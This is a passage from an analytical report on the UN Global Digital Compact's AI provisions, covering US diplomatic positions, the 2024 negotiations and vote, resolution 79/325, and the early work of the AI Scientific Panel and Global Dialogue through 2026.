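Many other governments and organisations shared the US concerns about duplication and cost, so the match between the text and the US position proves very little. Holding the dialogue alongside existing meetings suited the United States, but it also suited the G77, which had raised the UN's shortage of cash. In its *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024), the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, asked governments to delete the paragraph on the office and use existing forums. Lynch wrote that supporters of the ITU and UNESCO suspected the technology envoy of seeking authority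 over those agencies. USCIB, a US business council, raised concerns about the new language on AI and data governance with the co-facilitators on 20 May, days after they published Rev.1.

The fund is harder to judge. US officials had called any proposal for funds premature, and the $100 million target was gone by late June. Contributions would have been voluntary from the start, so the United States could have accepted the fund and paid nothing. It presumably objected to another permanent structure under the Secretary-General, and Lynch reported that governments in general balked at giving the Secretary-General a central role in AI governance.

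Several outcomes went against what the United States had wanted. It had asked governments not to create new panels or mechanisms, but they kept the panel in every draft. References to AI safety institutes and safety summits, which reflected American and British work, were removed. So was the aim of interoperable risk management, although the United States had recommended NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as the model in 2023. US diplomats may have traded away the references and the risk management aim, or not fought for them.

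### The broken silence and the vote

The co-facilitators tried to close the negotiations by putting Rev.3 under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. If one does, governments reopen only the disputed passages, according to DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024). ICANN (2024), which coordinates the internet's domain name system, reported that the co-facilitators issued the draft on 12 July and gave governments until 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July to object.

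Objections broke the silence. That evening Disspain (2024), in *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance*, listed the objectors as the G77, India, Russia, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the UK, the European Commission "and others". A group this varied can't have wanted the same corrections. Surasky learned that the paragraphs on AI governance, internet governance and follow-up were among those back in negotiation. The United States could have objected to any or all of the three, so its decision to break the silence is not by itself evidence that it was still opposing the AI panel.

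Outsiders could see very little at this stage. In Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), civil society groups complained that Rev.3, unlike the earlier drafts, was not public. According to DNSRF, non-governmental groups had no chance to comment between May and a session of two-minute statements on 22 August.

Rev.4 followed on 27 August, with a second silence deadline two days later. Most of the changes DNSRF identified concerned internet governance, and Alexander noted that the AI panel and dialogue remained. A comparison of Rev.3 with the adopted text shows a few late changes to the AI section, which governments probably agreed in August:

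- They removed a clause under which the panel's work "could" inform the dialogue, so the two bodies no longer had any formal connection.
- They added the word "voluntary" to the financing options, which protected potential donors.
- They turned the invitation to the Secretary-General into a request and told him to consider the Advisory Body's fund, which kept the idea alive for developing countries.

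The last two changes look like a bargain between donors and recipients, though nobody has published an account of one.

On 6 September the co-facilitators sent a final text to the President of the General Assembly. Alexander (2024), in *Latest on GDC*, shared it with the mailing list, and Justin Fair, the State Department's director for multilateral affairs in cyberspace and digital policy, replied that the co-facilitators had changed only two paragraphs since Rev.4. Another member said these covered internet shutdowns and harm to children online, so neither was about AI. Fair added that most delegations did not support reopening the Compact and were concentrating on the Pact for the Future. He did not say whether the United States was satisfied with the AI section, but gave no sign that it was trying to change it. Governments had broken the silence on the Pact too, as IISD's *Silence Broken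 on Summit of the Future Outcomes* (2024) reported, and were still negotiating it in September.

When the summit opened on 22 September, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact, with support from Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. The amendment, which did not mention AI, would have added that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African countries, moved that the Assembly take no action on it. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, and the Compact with it, without a vote, so no government voted on the AI paragraphs themselves.

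## After adoption: US reservations and the two bodies up to 2026

Blinken called Guterres on 14 September 2024 to voice support for achieving a Pact, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Secretary Blinken's Call with UN Secretary-General Guterres* (2024). He spoke at the Summit of the Future on 23 September, the day after the Assembly adopted the Compact. His speech referred to the Compact in only one phrase, saying that the United States had joined other members in "forging the Digital Global Compact", which gets the name slightly wrong. The United Nations record of the speech contains nothing about AI, the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. He came closest when he mentioned threats in cyberspace and the need to respect human rights equally online and offline.

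He gave more time to the Security Council, where the United States wanted two permanent seats for Africa and was ready to start negotiating on reform. He supported reforming the UN but distinguished this from "revisionism", meaning attempts to weaken the principles of the UN Charter. He called the Pact "a significant step" even though it left out some reforms the United States wanted.

The silence on AI may not mean much. Speakers had only a few minutes each, several ran out of time in mid-sentence, and the British foreign secretary, David Lammy, did not mention AI either. But other ministers did. France's Jean-Noël Barrot connected the Compact to the AI summit that France would host in February 2025, and Costa Rica's Arnoldo André Tinoco endorsed the Scientific Panel by name. At an earlier session that day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, backed the UN as "the main channel" for AI governance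 and promised an action plan on AI capacity-building (United Nations, 2024).

### Blinken's two AI speeches and the company partnership

Blinken did talk about AI that day, at two events outside the summit. The first was a meeting of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 41 governments that promotes human rights online. According to the department's transcript, *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Freedom Online Coalition Ministerial Event* (2024), he called the March resolution a landmark and said he hoped that it "sets a foundation going forward for AI". He then discussed work among democracies, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States had signed a few weeks earlier, and a new coalition statement on how governments should buy and use AI. He did not mention the Compact, a political commitment adopted the day before.

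The second event, at Grand Central Station, was about AI and development. Blinken's main argument there was that AI was leaving people behind because they lacked access or skills, and that fixing this was "in our national interest" and not an act of generosity. He called governance the foundation for making AI more inclusive, and then listed what the United States had done about it. In *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development Through Safe, Secure* (2024), the list runs as follows:

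- voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, such as security tests before release
- the G7's principles and code of conduct for advanced AI
- the AI summits in the United Kingdom and South Korea
- the March resolution
- a meeting of AI safety institutes and experts that the United States would host in November

Blinken said the United States had put the G7 and summit principles "at the heart of" the March resolution. This is his clearest statement of how he thought the process worked, with the United States and its partners writing the principles and the General Assembly endorsing them. He wanted multilateral organisations to have a voice in governing AI, alongside companies and civil society, but he did not mention the two UN bodies that governments had agreed to create the previous day.

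The new initiative was the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, between the State Department and eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The partners would give developers in low- and middle-income countries access to models, open-source tools and computing credits, and train people to use and adapt AI. They would also help build local datasets, including for indigenous languages, because models trained mostly on English text often work badly in other languages.

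The total funding is less clear than the headline figures suggest. Blinken announced $33 million in American aid, including $10 million to expand access. The department still had to work with Congress to provide the other $23 million, which would go to governance frameworks, human rights and development projects, and exchanges. He put the total from government and companies at over $100 million. But at the same event, Google's James Manyika cited a recent commitment of $120 million for skills training alone, and Microsoft's Brad Smith promised more than $12 billion over two years for data centres in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. The partnership's total evidently left out much of this. Microsoft's data centres are also a commercial investment that the company might well have made without a partnership.

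The total was about the size of the voluntary AI fund that governments had dropped from the Compact in the summer. Both were meant to help developing countries with computing power, data and skills. Unlike the fund, the partnership let the State Department and American companies choose the projects, and the companies could offer their own products. Developing countries might get help sooner from the partnership than from a UN fund that nobody had paid into. But they had no formal say in the partnership, which also depended on Congress and the next administration.

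Manyika, who had co-chaired the Advisory Body, was the only person on the stage to mention the Compact. He said he was delighted that the body's recommendations were part of the agreement.

### The reservations of 7 October

Governments put their views of the Pact and its annexes on record two weeks later. Lu, speaking for the United States, said it had also submitted a detailed list of clarifications in writing. The United Nations' *18th plenary meeting* (2024) officially records that he was "proud to have supported" the Compact and looked forward to engaging fully in carrying out the Pact.

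In his first reservation, he said the United States understood that the Pact and its annexes did not create or change any rights or obligations under international law. In particular, he supported good data protection and governance but saw "no valid basis" for the claim that international law required them. He also read the Pact's trade language on technology transfer as referring to voluntary transfers on mutually agreed terms, the condition the United States had already written into the March resolution.

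In his two sentences on AI itself, Lu cautioned against duplication, emphasised that nothing in the Compact "mandates a new United Nations office on artificial intelligence", and said that the United States did not support such an office.

Lu was right about the text. Governments had asked Guterres to propose an office for digital cooperation in general. Lu was presumably arguing against the small AI office that the Advisory Body had recommended, and perhaps also guarding against the risk that a general digital office would gradually become one. More significantly, he raised no objection in his speech to the scientific panel or the Global Dialogue, although it was an ideal occasion to repeat the American objection of April to a panel, or to accept the panel only on conditions. He repeated only the general caution about duplication from the spring argument.

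Other speakers that morning read the same paragraphs differently. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the Compact had sent "a clear political signal" on AI and wanted to maintain the UN's "leading role". He objected to governance "monopolized by a small circle or small block", an obvious reference to the G7 and similar groups. He called for universally recognised rules and standards, and for a mechanism in which all countries could take part equally. Governments had not promised most of this in the Compact. Cuba's delegate went about as far, saying the Compact had given the UN "a completely new and essential dimension" in the governance of AI.

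The European Union and the United Kingdom took positions closer to Lu's, with differences in emphasis. The EU asked for caution in the follow-up to avoid repeating conversations already under way in Geneva and at the IGF, and called a global AI fund "only one potential option" for financing. But it treated the panel and the dialogue as settled, and wanted human rights and the participation of non-governmental groups built into both. The British delegate welcomed the emphasis on independent scientific understanding of AI and said UN bodies should "complement, iterate and amplify" wider international work.

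The worry about duplication was therefore common among Western governments. The EU cited it as a reason to design the new bodies carefully, while Lu used it to set a limit. He was the only one of these speakers to rule out an institution that nobody had formally proposed to the Assembly.

### Resolution 79/325

Blinken left office before governments had a draft of the terms for either body. Costa Rica and Spain, the co-facilitators for this stage, published a paper on the main elements on 28 February 2025 and a zero draft on 19 March. Four revisions followed between May and July. On 26 August the General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote as resolution 79/325. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) sets out the terms.

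The Scientific Panel has 40 members, whose main job is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may tell governments what the evidence suggests about a risk, but not which law to pass. The co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

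Governments also agreed that the Secretary-General would run an open call for nominations and recommend a list of 40 members for the General Assembly to appoint. Governments do not each send a representative, but they make the final decision on the list, and any of them can ask for a vote on it.

The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each meeting includes a plenary open to all kinds of participants, a segment for senior government officials, thematic discussions and a presentation of the panel's report. The presentation restored the link between the two bodies that governments had cut from the Compact.

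The co-facilitators had most trouble with what the dialogue should lead to, as CADE traced through the drafts:

| Text | What would follow from the dialogue |
|---|---|
| Rev.3 (24 June 2025) | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Rev.4 (17 July 2025) | A declaration of "common understandings", negotiated between governments |
| Adopted text (26 August 2025) | Consultations between governments, led by the co-chairs of the second dialogue, to agree on common understandings as input to the 2027 review of the Compact |

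Each step weakened the outcome. A resolution or declaration would have given governments a negotiated text on AI governance to cite to one another for years, as they had cited the March resolution. Consultations might still produce an agreed list of priorities, but governments would have to decide separately what to do with it.

The terms are fairly favourable when measured against what US officials had asked for in 2024. The Assembly created no AI office and told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on staff from across the UN and on an existing working group of UN agencies. Companies, engineers and civil society can take part in the dialogue. Travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. Governments may decide at the 2027 review whether the terms of both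 bodies should continue.

An instruction to work within existing resources means that UN agencies have to take staff time from other work, at an organisation that was already short of cash. A panel without dedicated money may also rely more on members whose universities or employers can afford to release them, and those members are more likely to come from rich countries.

### The Trump administration and the panel

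The Trump administration allowed resolution 79/325 to pass in August 2025 without asking for a vote. The administration was much more hostile a month later, in the week of the dialogue's ceremonial launch in New York. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

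In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US Mission objected to the panel itself as an overreach of the UN's mandate, not just to particular members.

This goes well beyond the position of Blinken's department. In 2024 the department objected that new bodies were premature, which evidence of a gap could in principle have answered, and by October its explicit opposition had narrowed to an AI office. The Trump administration objects to the UN's authority to do this work at all, and no gap analysis would answer that objection. Still, neither administration wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance.

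Kratsios's phrase fits the two bodies poorly, because the panel cannot prescribe policy and the dialogue cannot bind anyone. A defender of the administration could answer that the danger lies in what the bodies may become. Some 2025 drafts provided for a negotiated text on AI governance, and China has said openly that it wants universal rules and a mechanism to go with them. The 2027 review would be an obvious occasion to try again. But a government with that worry has good reason to stay involved, because the review is also a chance to narrow or end the mandates.

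### The 2024 predictions

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The first full Global Dialogue followed in Geneva that month. The panel's members produced the report within about four months, so disagreement over technical questions did not paralyse them in the way US officials had feared in 2024. The report is weaker evidence that they can agree on contested questions, such as how likely advanced systems are to escape human control, because a review of existing research can present competing findings without choosing between them.

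The prediction about duplication has held up better. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit and already reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated experts to advise on it. When the UN panel assesses risk, it is bound to read many of the same papers and could easily reach similar conclusions.

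The two do differ in scope and in the governments behind them. The panel must also cover AI's opportunities and wider impacts, in areas such as farming, health care and jobs in countries that build no advanced models. Its members answer to the Assembly, where every state has a vote, including those outside the G7 and similar groups. A ministry in one of those states may trust a finding more if its own government helped appoint the experts. Whether that justifies a second review of the same research depends on how much of the panel's annual report is about risks that Bengio's group already covers.

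Governments addressed duplication in the dialogue mainly by scheduling its meetings alongside existing events. They attached the 2026 meeting to the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva, and the 2027 meeting to a UN forum on science and technology in New York. The dialogue and these events can still cover the same subjects, and officials at AI for Good were discussing AI governance before the dialogue existed. The dialogue adds a segment for governments, a scientific report for them to respond to and, after the second meeting, consultations on common priorities. The first consultations are due in 2027, just before the review at which governments can decide whether to keep either body.
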